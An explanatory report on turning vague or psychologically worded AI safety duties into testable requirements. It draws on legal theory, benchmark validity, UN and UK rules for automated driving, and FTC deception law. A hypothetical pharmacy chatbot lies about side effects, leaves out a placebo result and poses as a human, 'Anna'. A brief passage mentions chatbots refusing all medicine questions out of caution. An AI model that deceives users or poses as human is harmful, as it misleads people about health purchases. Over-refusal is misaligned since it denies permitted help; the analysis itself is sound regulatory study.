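# Vague or psychologically framed safety requirements for AI systems, and how they can be made workable

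## What makes a safety requirement vague or psychological, and what it takes to test one

Safety requirements for artificial intelligence are legal duties, usually on the company that builds or operates an AI system, to keep the system's behaviour within some limit. Some limits are numbers, but many of the newer ones are expressed in everyday words about people, such as that a system must not mislead or manipulate, must drive carefully, or must be truthful. A company can learn from these words what lawmakers care about, but not what an inspector will look at or how much of it amounts to a breach. Operationalising a requirement means specifying what to observe, who will observe it, and which threshold separates compliance from breach.

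Two duties of this kind are that an AI system "must not mislead users" and that it "must understand its impact". Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions in a day and 300 people come away believing something false. Whether the operator has misled users depends on whose mind the duty concerns, which could be that of each actual user, an average adult or the most credulous reader. If "mislead" implies an intention, the relevant mind is instead that of the chatbot or the people who built it. The answer also depends on how many false beliefs the law tolerates, since no chatbot or newspaper could meet a limit of zero. Someone also has to judge, whether a court, a regulator, a panel of specialists or the developer's own software.

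The duty to understand leaves even more open. The one who has to understand could be the system, its engineers or the office worker who uses it. Because understanding comes in degrees, counting breaches makes little sense, and the drafter would have to say how much understanding is enough. An examiner would then have to decide whether correct answers to questions prove that much understanding.

These examples show two separate problems. A requirement is vague when its wording leaves open, in a large share of real cases, whether a system meets it. It is psychologically framed when it names a mental state or trait of the system or its user. Either problem can occur without the other. The European Union's AI Act requires that the data behind high-risk systems have "appropriate statistical properties", which is vague but names no mental state. A requirement that 95 of 100 randomly chosen adults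 know, after reading a chatbot's answer, that a product is not a medicine is psychologically framed but has a clear threshold. Fixing a vague requirement means specifying what counts as meeting it, while testing a psychologically framed one means deciding whose mind matters and what evidence will reveal its state.

### Rules, standards and types of regulation

Lawyers call precisely worded requirements rules and openly worded ones standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the two by how much effort they take and when that effort is made. A rule takes more effort to write because lawmakers decide its content before anyone acts. A standard takes less, but everyone who must obey it has to work out what it means, and so does the judge who later applies it.

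Suppose a rule costs €2 million to write and €10 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs €200,000 to write and €100 per application. The rule is cheaper overall if it is applied more than 20,000 times. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can find out cheaply what it demands. But rules fit some situations badly. The speed limit penalises a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road, yet permits driving at 50 in thick fog.

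The operator of an AI chatbot has to judge millions of times whether an answer is misleading, which favours having a rule. But nobody can yet say with confidence what the rule should contain, so writing one takes more work.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese divides regulation more finely, by whether the law specifies an action or an outcome, and whether it targets one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* summarises the four resulting types, and Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, gives short examples of each. The last column applies each type to the sample duty.

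| Type | What the law fixes | Everyday example | Version of "must not mislead users" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | A particular action | Install a particular type of valve | Display a set notice that the user is talking to a machine |
| Performance-based | A measurable output | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level | Give at most 2 false answers per 100 on a set list of questions |
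| Management-based | Planning and internal control | A food processor must assess its safety risks and plan to reduce them | Look for ways in which answers mislead, correct them and keep records |
| General duty | Avoidance of the harm itself | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | "Must not mislead users" |

As it stands, the sample duty is a general duty clause. Coglianese notes that such clauses penalize firms only after harm occurs and give little direction to firms that don't know what to do. Prescriptive rules are easier to follow and enforce, though the same rule may not suit every case. Performance limits leave firms free to choose their methods but can encourage "teaching to the test". He also warns that systematic evidence on these advantages and drawbacks is scarce.

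Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI regulation should be mainly management-based, because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for uniform designs or tests. A ban on using race as a variable, for instance, will not stop a model from discriminating by postal code. They accept performance tests for narrow functions, such as AI-assisted braking, and prescriptive rules where the right response is obvious, such as showing a crisis line to a user who asks about self-harm. As an example of the management approach, they cite Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management throughout a system's life.

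This solution mostly moves the vagueness elsewhere. Coglianese and Lazer concede in *Management-Based Regulation* that "good management" is itself ambiguous. An inspector can verify that a company has a plan for finding misleading answers and still have no way to measure whether the answers mislead.

### Why lawmakers choose open wording, and what it costs

European product law uses broad wording on purpose. Legislators set the required outcomes, called essential requirements, and standards bodies then write the technical detail, called harmonised standards. The newsletter adamleonsmith gives three reasons: manufacturers can find new ways to reach the goal, engineers rather than legislators settle technical matters, and committees can revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

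The scheme depends on the standards, and legislators have left the most contested terms for the standards bodies to define. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, described the Act's duties as "deliberately open-ended" and the AI standards of that time as immature. They also found that this gap might persist because members of the European standards bodies were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. The members felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority, and civil-society groups agreed with them that such decisions belong in the democratic process.

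Critics of open wording make three complaints, one of which is about fair notice. According to Kaplow, a standard gets its content only after people have acted, so a company may not learn what the standard prohibited until it is punished. Until then, providers have to define the requirements themselves, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) observes of the AI Act. Large firms can hire lawyers to do this, but Pouget and Zuhdi note that unclear duties in the EU's data protection law disproportionately burdened small and medium-sized firms.

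The complaint about uneven enforcement bears most directly on testing. Each duty in the AI Act has to become a test or a procedure, and *MARLA* (2026) points out that if every operator does this ad hoc, the results are hard to compare across companies, sectors or member states. Two firms could both report that their chatbots do not mislead, one after counting factual errors and the other after surveying customers.

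Finally, a company that cannot tell what a requirement allows may be far more cautious than it needs to be, for example by having its chatbot refuse every question about medicines. It is hard to say how common this is. A UK government review of goal-based regulation lists risk aversion among the factors that shape firms' incentives to comply, but it found little systematic empirical work. It also found that few regimes rely purely on goals or purely on detailed rules. Regulators commonly supplement a broad goal with non-binding guidelines or safe harbours, which describe conduct they promise to treat as compliant.

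### Four ways to check a requirement

A fixed test has inputs, scoring and a pass mark that are set in advance and do not depend on who runs it. Pouget and Zuhdi offer a model from medicine, the European specification for diagnostic tests for HIV and SARS-CoV-2. It specifies how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, what to record and which thresholds the product must exceed. A counterpart for "must not mislead" would be a list of questions, an answer key and a maximum share of errors. An AI judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs against written criteria, often marks the answers. Such a test is easy to repeat, but it can find only the errors its designers thought to look for.

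In a human-subject experiment, researchers measure how the system affects real people. They might randomly assign volunteers to read either the chatbot's answer or a neutral text, then ask everyone the same factual questions. The difference between the groups estimates the chatbot's effect on belief. This method comes closest to measuring what "mislead" means, but it requires recruiting participants, and ethics limit what researchers may expose them to.

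Expert assessment relies on qualified people who are free to choose what to examine and how to weigh it. An expert can notice that a technically true answer leaves out the one fact a patient needed, even if the answer matches an answer key. Another expert might not think the omission matters.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Coglianese mentions it as a form of regulation in which the authority approves a firm's plan before operations begin. The developer must state what "not misleading" means for its product, explain why the evidence supports the claim, and answer the obvious objections. The evidence may come from tests, experiments and experts, so a safety case organises the other methods rather than replacing them.

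### Measuring the right thing

Whichever method a regulator picks, the result is useful only if it has construct validity, meaning that it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes the steps from a term to a measurement. People start with a background concept, the loose set of things the term can mean. They then choose one explicit definition, called a systematised concept, build an instrument and take measurements. A vague statute provides only the background concept. For "mislead", that includes lies, half-truths, omissions and unearned confidence, while a systematised concept might be "the reader now holds a false belief about the product's safety that she did not hold before".

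*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the evidence that can show whether the steps succeeded. The test should cover the whole concept, not just the part that is easy to score. Its results should track an outside sign of the concept, agree with other measures of it, and diverge from measures of other concepts.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied the last two checks to 56 benchmarks (sets of test items with a scoring method) by running 53 models on them. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Some of the benchmarks may be invalid, or their designers may have had different but defensible ideas of the concept. The result for BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, is harder to defend, because its accuracy score correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. That score is often the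 only bias result that companies publish with a new model. A law that required "a recognised test for bias" could therefore end up rewarding models for reasoning well rather than for being unbiased.

A single benchmark can have the same problem. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour, measures one underlying tendency to refuse. If it does, a single number per AI model should be enough to predict which prompts that model refuses. They fitted statistical models to part of the results from 81 AI models on 398 prompts, then scored predictions on the rest by log-loss, where lower is better. Using separate numbers for direct requests, requests wrapped in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text reduced the log-loss to 0.258, from 0.322 for the best version with a single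 number. This means the typical probability given to what actually happened rose from about 72 to 77 per cent. The gain is moderate and the pool of AI models small, but other checks in the study also pointed to more than one tendency.

Of HarmBench's 400 prompts, 56 concern chemical and biological harm and 100 concern copyright. A system that failed every chemical and biological prompt but no others would pass 86 per cent of the test, while one that failed every copyright prompt but no others would pass 75 per cent. If the law set the pass mark at 80 per cent, it would allow the system that helps with weapons and ban the one that reproduces song lyrics.

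Where people do the judging, a regulator also needs inter-rater agreement: independent assessors should reach the same verdict on the same material. The raw percentage flatters them when breaches are rare. Say two assessors each read the same 100 chatbot answers. Both call 5 answers misleading and 85 acceptable, and they split on the other 10, with each assessor alone in flagging 5. They agree on 90 per cent. But each flagged 10 answers in all, so if they had flagged at random at that rate they would still have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

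κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Had each assessor flagged half of the answers, the same 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The kappa here is lower because the assessors agreed on only 5 of the 15 answers that either of them flagged, and those 15 are the cases a company would contest.

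High agreement between assessors does not prove that a test is valid. Two assessors trained to count factual errors may agree perfectly and both miss every misleading omission. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, which can give reproducible scores while systematically leaving out parts of the concept they are meant to measure.

### Does psychological wording assume a mind that is not there?

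Some critics think better measurement will not fix certain requirements, because their terms describe a different kind of thing from an AI system. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that terms such as learning, values, compliance and trust come from psychology and the study of organisations, where they describe a continuous being with a body, a history and an inner life. In their view, people who apply these terms to AI systems import those assumptions without noticing, and then write rules for an entity that does not exist.

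They identify six assumptions:

- a single self persists over time;
- behaviour reveals inner states;
- growing ability brings maturity;
- bodily feeling holds an agent back from harmful acts;
- consistent conduct shows a stable character;
- accountability requires an understanding of consequences.

Behaviour that would indicate intent or character in a person is not reliable evidence of them in an AI system. An employer may infer from an employee's good conduct over a year how she will act in an unfamiliar situation, but a model's good conduct over a year is evidence only of how it behaves under that year's conditions. This argument leaves open whether machines are conscious.

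From the six assumptions, the authors derive six questions to ask about any governance document, and they apply them to the AI Act. They argue that Article 5's ban on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" attributes purpose to software, and they would replace it with "output-effect analysis". They object to the legal category of "emotion recognition" because the Act's own preamble contains doubts about the science behind it. Article 14 requires human overseers to "properly understand" a system's capacities and limitations, as if a network with billions of parameters could be understood the way a colleague can. Article 15 requires systems to "perform consistently", but a system can be consistently wrong, so they would prefer "documented performance metrics within specified tolerances".

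These findings differ in strength. The criticism of Article 15 is persuasive, although someone must still specify the tolerances, so the new wording shows where the requirement is vague but doesn't make it precise. The criticism of Article 14 is weaker, because that duty requires understanding from human beings, who are capable of it even though the task is hard. The prohibition in Article 5 applies to the people who market or use a system, and it covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. Lasser-Chere and colleagues themselves quote the Act's statement that a provider need not intend significant harm. Their paper is a conceptual analysis without new data, and two of the three authors work for Redpanda, a company whose product they cite as one way to build the controls they recommend.

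A more general reply is that companies have no minds either, and courts still decide what a company knew. The paper describes two legal approaches. Under strict liability, courts drop the mental element and ask whether the harm occurred. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, they treat what a company's staff know between them as the company's knowledge, as an American appeals court did in 1987 with a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. Lasser-Chere and colleagues take this history as a reason to abandon psychological vocabulary, but it supports keeping the vocabulary at least as well, since the courts kept the word "knowledge" and changed what proves it. They come close to this view when they advise firms to use technical terms internally and map each one to the legal term that binds them.

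The comparison with companies is limited because a court can question the people behind a company and read their e-mails. A model's explanation of its own behaviour comes from the same statistical process as the behaviour, so it is not independent evidence. When a duty concerns the user's mind, as a duty not to "mislead" does on most readings, investigators can at least ask users what they came to believe. When a duty requires the system itself to understand something, they have to rely mainly on its outputs and on records it did not write.

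## "Careful and competent": how a standard for human drivers was turned into numbers for automated vehicles

"Careful" describes a person's attitude and "competent" a person's skill, so a law that applies both words to a vehicle is psychologically framed. Regulators can still test a vehicle against this standard without knowing its inner states, because courts already judge human drivers by their conduct. In British law, driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. Vehicle regulators have specified how quickly this imaginary driver reacts and how hard they brake.

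They did so in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake within a lane while the person in the driving seat does something else. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and UN treaty records list 57 parties to it. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the amended version of 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

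Under the regulation, a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Where no more specific rule applies, it must keep risks as low as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same words. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but the section contains no numbers.

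### A simulated driver with fixed reactions

The UN regulation uses simulation to decide which collisions are preventable. In a cut-in, for example, a slower car in the next lane moves in front of the automated vehicle. An engineer simulates a human driver in the automated vehicle's place and calculates whether that driver would have avoided the crash. If so, the collision counts as preventable, and the automated system should avoid it too.

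The regulation offers two simulated drivers. The first, called performance model 1, reacts to a cut-in as follows:

1. It ignores the other car until that car's centre has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, since drivers normally wander that much.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. It brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
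5. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², on a dry road.

Suppose the automated vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 30, so the gap closes at 8.333 metres per second. The other car starts from the middle of its lane and moves sideways at a steady 1 metre per second. It leaves the 0.375-metre zone after 0.375 seconds, and the simulated driver starts braking 1.15 seconds later, at 1.525 seconds. The gap shrinks in three stages:

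- before braking: 8.333 × 1.525 ≈ 12.71 m
- while braking builds up: 8.333 × 0.6 − (12.65 × 0.6³) / 6 ≈ 4.54 m
- at full braking, from a remaining closing speed of 6.06 m/s: 6.06² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 2.42 m

The total is about 19.7 metres. If the gap was 22 metres when the other car began to move over, the simulated driver avoids the other car with 2.3 metres to spare, so the collision is preventable. If the gap was 17 metres, the simulated driver hits it at a closing speed of about 23 km/h. An automated vehicle that crashed in that same situation would not have fallen below this standard.

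For simple cut-ins the regulation also has a binding formula. It applies when the other car holds its speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds before its front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. At that point the system must be able to avoid a collision if

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The formula describes a vehicle that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at a constant 6 m/s². In the example, the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres across its tyres, it reaches this point 1.15 seconds after it starts to move. By then the gap has shrunk by 9.6 metres, so the system must avoid the collision whenever the original gap exceeded about 18.3 metres. The formula is therefore slightly stricter here than the simulated driver.

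The formula does not cover a cut-in at 17 metres, so the general "competent and careful" clause applies. The result depends on which simulated driver the assessor uses, because the two behave quite differently.

### A more cautious simulated driver

Performance model 2, known as the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the danger, rather than waiting for the other car to leave a zone. "Fuzzy" refers to a kind of logic in which a situation can be partly safe, with a score between 0 and 1.

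One score measures whether the automated vehicle could still stop comfortably if the other car braked as hard as it could. With the speeds in the example, the score starts to rise when the gap falls below

16.67 × 0.75 + 16.67² / (2 × 4) − 8.33² / (2 × 7) + 2 + 2 ≈ 46 m

The first term is the distance covered during a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, and the second is the distance needed for a comfortable stop at 4 m/s². The third subtracts the other car's emergency stopping distance, and the regulation's equations add a 2-metre margin twice. A second score covers imminent collisions and raises the braking to as much as 6 m/s². In this example, performance model 1 does not brake until the other car is less than 16.7 metres, or 2 seconds, away.

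When the other car starts to move over 17 metres away, the fuzzy model begins braking after 0.75 seconds. Even if it never brakes harder than 4 m/s², it needs only about 16.2 metres to avoid the collision. The table compares the results for three starting gaps.

| Gap when the other car starts to move over | Binding formula | Performance model 1 | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m | Must avoid | Preventable | Preventable |
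| 19 m | Must avoid | Unpreventable | Preventable |
| 17 m | Does not apply | Unpreventable | Preventable |

The same annex gives exact numbers for both models, and the regulation lets assessors take guidance from either and does not rank the two. If a system crashes in the 17-metre case, its manufacturer could cite the first model, and an authority that wanted to refuse approval could cite the second.

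### Comparing the simulated drivers with real ones

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested whether either model resembles a careful and competent driver. They took 38 near-crash cut-ins from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers over two years. For each one, they reconstructed both vehicles' movements, removed the driver's evasive braking, and put each model in control of that driver's car. If the driver had not reacted at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

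| | Performance model 1 | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Compared with the real driver | Later in 27 of 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The real drivers avoided all 38 crashes. They were probably not exceptional drivers, since two-thirds were under 35 and many had got into situations that required hard braking. A careful driver should, if anything, have reacted sooner than they did, which makes the first model's delay harder to defend.

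All three of its crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. The simulated driver always starts braking 1.15 seconds after the car leaves the zone, however fast the car is moving sideways. If the car in the earlier example moved sideways at 2 metres per second, it would enter the automated vehicle's path after about 0.85 seconds, but the simulated driver would start braking only after 1.34 seconds. Olleja and colleagues also note that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for the model's parameter values.

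The fuzzy model has the opposite fault of sometimes braking too early. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the real driver, and once it reacted to a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues argue that a competent driver would not brake for every small sideways movement in the next lane. This can also make the standard too strict. If a car drifts slightly, straightens up and then suddenly swerves across, the fuzzy model might avoid a crash because it had already slowed for the harmless drift, while a good human driver might have had no reason to slow.

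The study is small and covers only cut-ins on fairly straight roads in which the driver braked rather than steered. It also excluded crashes, which favours the human drivers, although only 3 of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The exact percentages could change with a larger sample, but the late braking is less likely to disappear because it follows from the fixed delays.

Earlier evidence had favoured the fuzzy model. Its developers compared four models on recorded traffic, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the technology company Mobileye's set of mathematical rules for safe distances. Like performance model 1, Mobileye's rules assume a driver who either reacts fully or doesn't react at all. The developers found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable cut-ins and that their own model was best at classifying real traffic. Because of these results,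 the model was included in the proposal to amend the regulation. But the data came from everyday motorway driving, which contains few of the emergencies the regulation covers. Even in that data, the fuzzy model often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking.

Waymo, an American robotaxi company, has used another kind of reference driver, who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. This removes distraction and fatigue, but an attentive driver can still be careless, for example by following too closely or approaching a blind bend too fast. UN Regulation No. 157 uses the term "attentive human driver performance models" for its simulations, and "attentive" describes the first model more accurately than "competent and careful" does.

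### What a braking model leaves out

Both UN models cover only three situations: the cut-in, the cut-out, where the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary one, and sudden braking by the vehicle ahead. Both simulated drivers can only brake, although a person might steer around the danger. Neither model covers courtesy, such as making room for a lorry that needs to merge.

Other parts of the regulation cover some of this. The rules for lane changes, for example, make one form of courtesy measurable. An automated vehicle changing lanes must aim not to make an approaching vehicle slow down. If that is unavoidable, the approaching vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap between the two must never be shorter than the distance the automated vehicle travels in one second.

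The regulation requires the system to "demonstrate anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users and, if a vehicle approaches in the wrong direction, to "implement strategies" to reduce the effects of a collision, but it sets no number for either duty. The lack of numbers may be tolerable on a motorway, where traffic moves in one direction and strange events are rare. In a town, a vehicle also has to deal with children between parked cars, hand signals from a police officer and wobbling cyclists, and nobody could write a separate formula for every such scene.

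### Audits and safety cases

The regulation fills part of this gap with an audit. The manufacturer must document how the system works, how it handles faults and why it is free of unreasonable risk. The approval authority then uses "targeted spot checks and tests" to verify that the argument is strong enough and that the company follows the processes it describes. The regulation also includes track tests and public road tests. Varying the checks without notice is useful because a manufacturer that knows a test in advance can design a product to pass it, as some carmakers did with emissions tests.

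The original vagueness remains in the audit. The regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", so the auditor still has to rely on the same imaginary driver.

The duty to detect whether the human driver is attentive is a better example of how numbers and judgement can work together. The system may treat the driver as attentive if it confirms that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, or that the driver's head is turned towards the driving task. These criteria are imperfect, because someone can look at the road while thinking about something else, but an inspector can check them. A manufacturer may use other criteria if they are equally safe, but it must declare them and give the authority supporting evidence to assess.

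Audits before approval also miss problems that appear only in use. In April 2026 the carmakers' association OICA submitted a proposal on this part of the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, manufacturers would have to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the approval authority. Authorities would then have 14 days to upload information about remedies to a shared database.

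The new global rules on automated driving go further in this direction. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They consist of two instruments, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), a much wider scope than that of the lane-keeping rules.

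The standard itself has hardly changed. As a general concept, the regulation requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". What has changed is how a manufacturer proves it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, explains that it relies on a safety case rather than on a single performance figure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the other main duties:

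- a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks;
- validation through simulation, track tests and driving on real roads;
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service.

A safety case can cover the wobbling cyclist and the police officer's hand signals, which the braking models cannot. But two manufacturers may choose different imaginary drivers and both present a coherent argument. In May 2026, the UK tried to address this with a proposal for the guidance that accompanies the regulation. Under the proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the "competent and careful" standard and take account of national differences. They could use a simulated reference driver or a list of behaviours. The authority could then see what each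 manufacturer had chosen, but manufacturers could still choose differently.

The rules do not yet bind anyone. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July started the formal process, under which Regulation No. 185 will apply to every party to the underlying agreement that does not object or opt out. The UK government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the start of an evolving framework rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology.

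### The British list of behaviours

The UK has chosen to define the standard through behaviours rather than a simulated driver. On 17 June 2026 the Department for Transport published draft principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act also allows a higher one. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that a stricter British rule would depart from the UN regulation and delay vehicles that could save lives.

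The public has been less sure. When the previous government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. In a 2025 call for evidence, some respondents thought it too low for machines that never get tired, while others pointed out that it is already higher than the standard of the average driver. In six public workshops commissioned by the department, participants often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, but they accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than average.

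Respondents and workshop participants found it much easier to list what careful drivers do. The department grouped their answers into controlling the vehicle, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to conditions. It then added points specific to automated vehicles and arrived at ten principles. For instance, a vehicle should behave predictably, interact safely with emergency services and operate only within the limits of its design.

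These principles cover much of what the UN braking models omit, but they are not yet tests. One calls for "timely and contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm", and an assessor still has to decide what is timely and appropriate. The draft does restrict the choice of imaginary driver. If a manufacturer uses data from human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances and be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

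The department rejected suggestions of a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because small early fleets would not produce enough data. Suppose careful drivers have one serious collision every 10 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one before its operator could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. (A fleet with the same rate would have a 5 per cent chance of getting that far, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.) An authority has to decide whether to admit a new vehicle before it has driven that many miles. The department also found it hard to choose a benchmark, because collision rates vary between types of road and some police data are unreliable.

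Large fleets can produce such evidence later. The consultation cites Waymo research that found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. This is a strong result, but it comes from the company's own research and, as the department reads it, compares the vehicles with an average driver. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the figure cannot show how the vehicles compare with careful drivers.

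Before approval, people who know how to assess driving will make much of the judgement. The UK agency that runs driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt the examiners' framework to automated vehicles, at first for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This ties the standard to a recognisable level of skill, and examiners can notice hesitation or discourtesy that a braking formula would not record. But *Automated vehicles* gives no figures on how often two examiners would agree about the same drive.

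The rest of the British system is not yet in place. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* set out a plan to have the necessary secondary legislation by the second half of 2027. Once automated vehicles are in use, the transport secretary must publish a yearly assessment of whether their performance is consistent with the principles. The same monitoring will cover the Act's other aim, that roads in Great Britain should be safer with automated vehicles than without them.

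## "Not misleading users": consumer-law tests and honesty tests for language models

A duty not to mislead is harder to check than a duty to drive carefully. Regulators can judge a vehicle's driving by watching how it moves, but whether a statement misleads depends on what people come to believe, and the same sentence can inform one reader and mislead another.

Suppose a shopper asks an online pharmacy's chatbot about a herbal sleep aid and gets a reply with four different faults. The chatbot says that a pack holds 30 tablets, that no customer has reported side effects, and that 80 per cent of people in a trial slept better within a week. It signs the message "Anna from the customer team".

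| What the chatbot wrote | What is wrong with it | Type of fault | What an examiner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pack holds 30 tablets | It holds 20, and the chatbot gives the wrong number however anyone asks | Error | The true number |
| No customer has reported side effects | Asked neutrally, the same chatbot answers that some customers felt dizzy | Lie | The chatbot's other answers |
| 80 per cent slept better | This is true, but so did 78 per cent of those who took a dummy pill | Misleading truth | Evidence of what readers conclude |
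| "Anna from the customer team" | No human wrote the message | Passing as human | Evidence of whom readers think they are talking to |

"Lie" here means only a statement that contradicts the system's other answers. A ban on false statements would not cover the trial result, which is probably the most persuasive part of the reply. A ban on lies would cover neither the trial result nor the number of tablets.

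### How consumer law decides what is misleading

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has a standard that can cover all four faults without proof of intent. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
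3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

Because the first condition concerns likelihood, the FTC does not have to find anyone who was misled. The condition also covers true statements that create a false impression by leaving something out. The 80 per cent figure suggests that the sleep aid works, so leaving out the dummy-pill result could be deceptive. But the FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even when consumers would benefit from the missing information.

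The second condition specifies whose interpretation counts. A company is not liable for every odd misreading, such as a belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough. If a seller targets children or terminally ill people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. This could matter a great deal for chatbots, since users often reveal their age or illness in conversation.

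The materiality requirement excludes trivial mistakes. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health, safety, cost or whether a product works are material. A seller can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that consumers did not care about the claim.

The standard is still vague, because the FTC does not say what percentage counts as a significant minority. It is workable largely because courts have decided many cases under it and agree on what counts as evidence. The FTC's *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation* (2002) describes how the agency proves what an advertisement implies. In the vast majority of cases, its lawyers analyse the words and pictures as a whole. If the meaning is unclear, they may commission a copy test, a survey in which consumers see the advertisement and answer questions about it. In 2002 this cost $20,000 to $50,000 for a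 common consumer product, excluding survey design. Specialists in marketing or consumer behaviour can also testify, but they must support their reading with research or accepted principles.

### Measuring false beliefs with a control group

A survey that only records people's beliefs cannot show where those beliefs came from. For example, many shoppers may already think that herbal sleep aids work. In *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, a chapter of a manual for American judges, Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025) therefore recommend a randomised experiment with human subjects, in which the control group sees a version of the disputed material that lacks the disputed feature but is otherwise as similar as possible.

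Suppose 400 shoppers take part in a survey about the sleep aid. Half read the chatbot's original reply, while the other half read a version that includes the dummy-pill result. All of them then say whether the trial showed the product to work much better than a dummy pill. To borrow the percentages from an example in the guide, 40 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second say yes:

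share misled by the omission = 40% − 8% = 32 percentage points

The 8 per cent may have guessed, misread the text or relied on what they already believed. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true effect probably lies between 24 and 40 points. Most people would call that a significant minority.

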